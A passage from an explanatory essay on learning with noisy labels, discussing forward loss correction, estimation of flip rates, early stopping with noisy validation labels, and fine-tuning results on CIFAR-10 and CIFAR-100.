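Forward correction doesn't prevent memorisation either. With flip rates of 30% for class +1 and 10% for class −1, a model that assigns probability 1 to the true class has an average corrected loss of 0.61 on class +1 examples, compared with 0.28 for a model that assigns probability 1 to every recorded label.

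Designers of robust losses object that the flip probabilities are rarely known. Patrini and colleagues estimate them by first training a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they find an input that almost certainly belongs to it and use the network's predictions for that input as the estimated flip probabilities. If the network has memorised the labels, it will predict the recorded label with near certainty, and the noise estimate will be too low.

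Underestimating the flip rate can undo the benefit. In the last example, assuming a flip rate of 10% instead of 30% gives u = 0.42/0.9 = 0.47, and the model predicts the wrong class again. It predicts the right class only if the estimate is above 16%. If the errors also depend on the individual image, as they do in Wei and colleagues' human labels, no single table of flip probabilities is correct for every input.

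### Stopping before memorisation

Another way to keep cross-entropy is to stop training before the network fits the wrong labels. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that this can work even for networks large enough to memorise every training label. In their setting, the first few training steps fit the correct labels and essentially ignore the wrong ones. To fit the wrong labels, the weights must move far from their starting values, which takes many more steps. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and makes specific assumptions about the data, so it doesn't guarantee the same for modern image classifiers.

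The practical difficulty is knowing when to stop. The usual method is to monitor accuracy on held-out examples, and a common objection is that their labels must be clean. Toner and Storkey, in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, showed that noisy labels can be enough. Under symmetric noise, the 2017 formula for the 0–1 loss gives

noisy error = η + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × clean error

The epoch with the highest expected accuracy on noisy labels therefore also has the highest accuracy on clean labels. The same symmetry that makes MAE noise-tolerant makes accuracy on noisy labels a valid way to choose when to stop training, even if the training loss is cross-entropy.

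Accuracy on noisy held-out labels is a less precise guide to when to stop training than accuracy on clean ones. With ten classes and 40% noise, clean accuracies of 85% and 80% become noisy accuracies of 51.7% and 48.9%, so a one-point difference shrinks to 0.56 points. Accuracy measured on 5,000 held-out examples has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the chosen epoch may be slightly too early or too late.

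Systematic label errors can mislead early stopping. Toner and Storkey show eight images labelled "chihuahua", four of which are actually muffins. A classifier that identifies all eight correctly scores only 50% on these labels. If muffins are usually labelled "chihuahua", a classifier that learns this mistake will score higher, and early stopping may select it. Their theory supports early stopping only for symmetric noise, but they report that it also worked with other kinds of noise and with six robust losses.

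In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) choose when to stop training without using held-out examples. Their method, Label Wave, tracks how much the network's predictions on the training set change from one epoch to the next. They observed that these changes usually reach a minimum just before the network starts to fit many wrong labels, so they stop training there. This pattern is empirical, not proven, but the method worked in a range of settings and also improved existing methods for noisy labels.

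### Experiments that bear on the dispute

Researchers who would ignore the noise and those who design robust losses often study different situations. The first group predicts that the loss should matter little when a simple classifier is trained on fixed features, and Zhu and colleagues' comparison of losses supports them. The second group predicts that a large network trained from scratch to completion with cross-entropy will memorise wrong labels and lose accuracy. The 2025 and 2026 benchmarks support this, as the newer losses beat cross-entropy by up to 29 points on CIFAR-10 at 40% symmetric noise.

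Fine-tuning lies between these situations. Zhu and colleagues first trained a linear classifier on features from a small version of DINOv2, then trained the whole network.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% human noise | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% human noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier only | 96.1% | 91.1% | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| Followed by fine-tuning | 98.2% | 67.4% | 90.0% | 64.8% |

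Fine-tuning on clean labels improved accuracy, but fine-tuning on the noisy CIFAR-10 labels reduced it by 24 points. The extra flexibility caused this drop, even though a more flexible model solved Long and Servedio's problem. The two results are compatible because the failure Long and Servedio showed occurs even with unlimited data, whereas memorisation is a problem of finite samples.

The experiment doesn't show whether a robust loss would have prevented the drop, because Zhu and colleagues did not report fine-tuning with one. A direct test would fine-tune the same network with cross-entropy and with a robust loss, tune the learning rate and regularisation separately for each, and choose the stopping point by accuracy on noisy held-out labels. If memorisation late in training is the main problem, the two losses should perform about equally well. If a network trained with cross-entropy starts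 to fit wrong labels before it has learned the difficult correct ones, the robust loss should still do better.

Existing results are mixed on whether the loss is to blame. Cross-entropy beat MAE in Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments, which reported each network at its best epoch. It also came within two points of a newer loss on Clothing1M, where training started from a pre-trained network. But Li and Wang's network did poorly despite early stopping and fixed features, and early-learning regularisation improved on it by ten points under symmetric noise.
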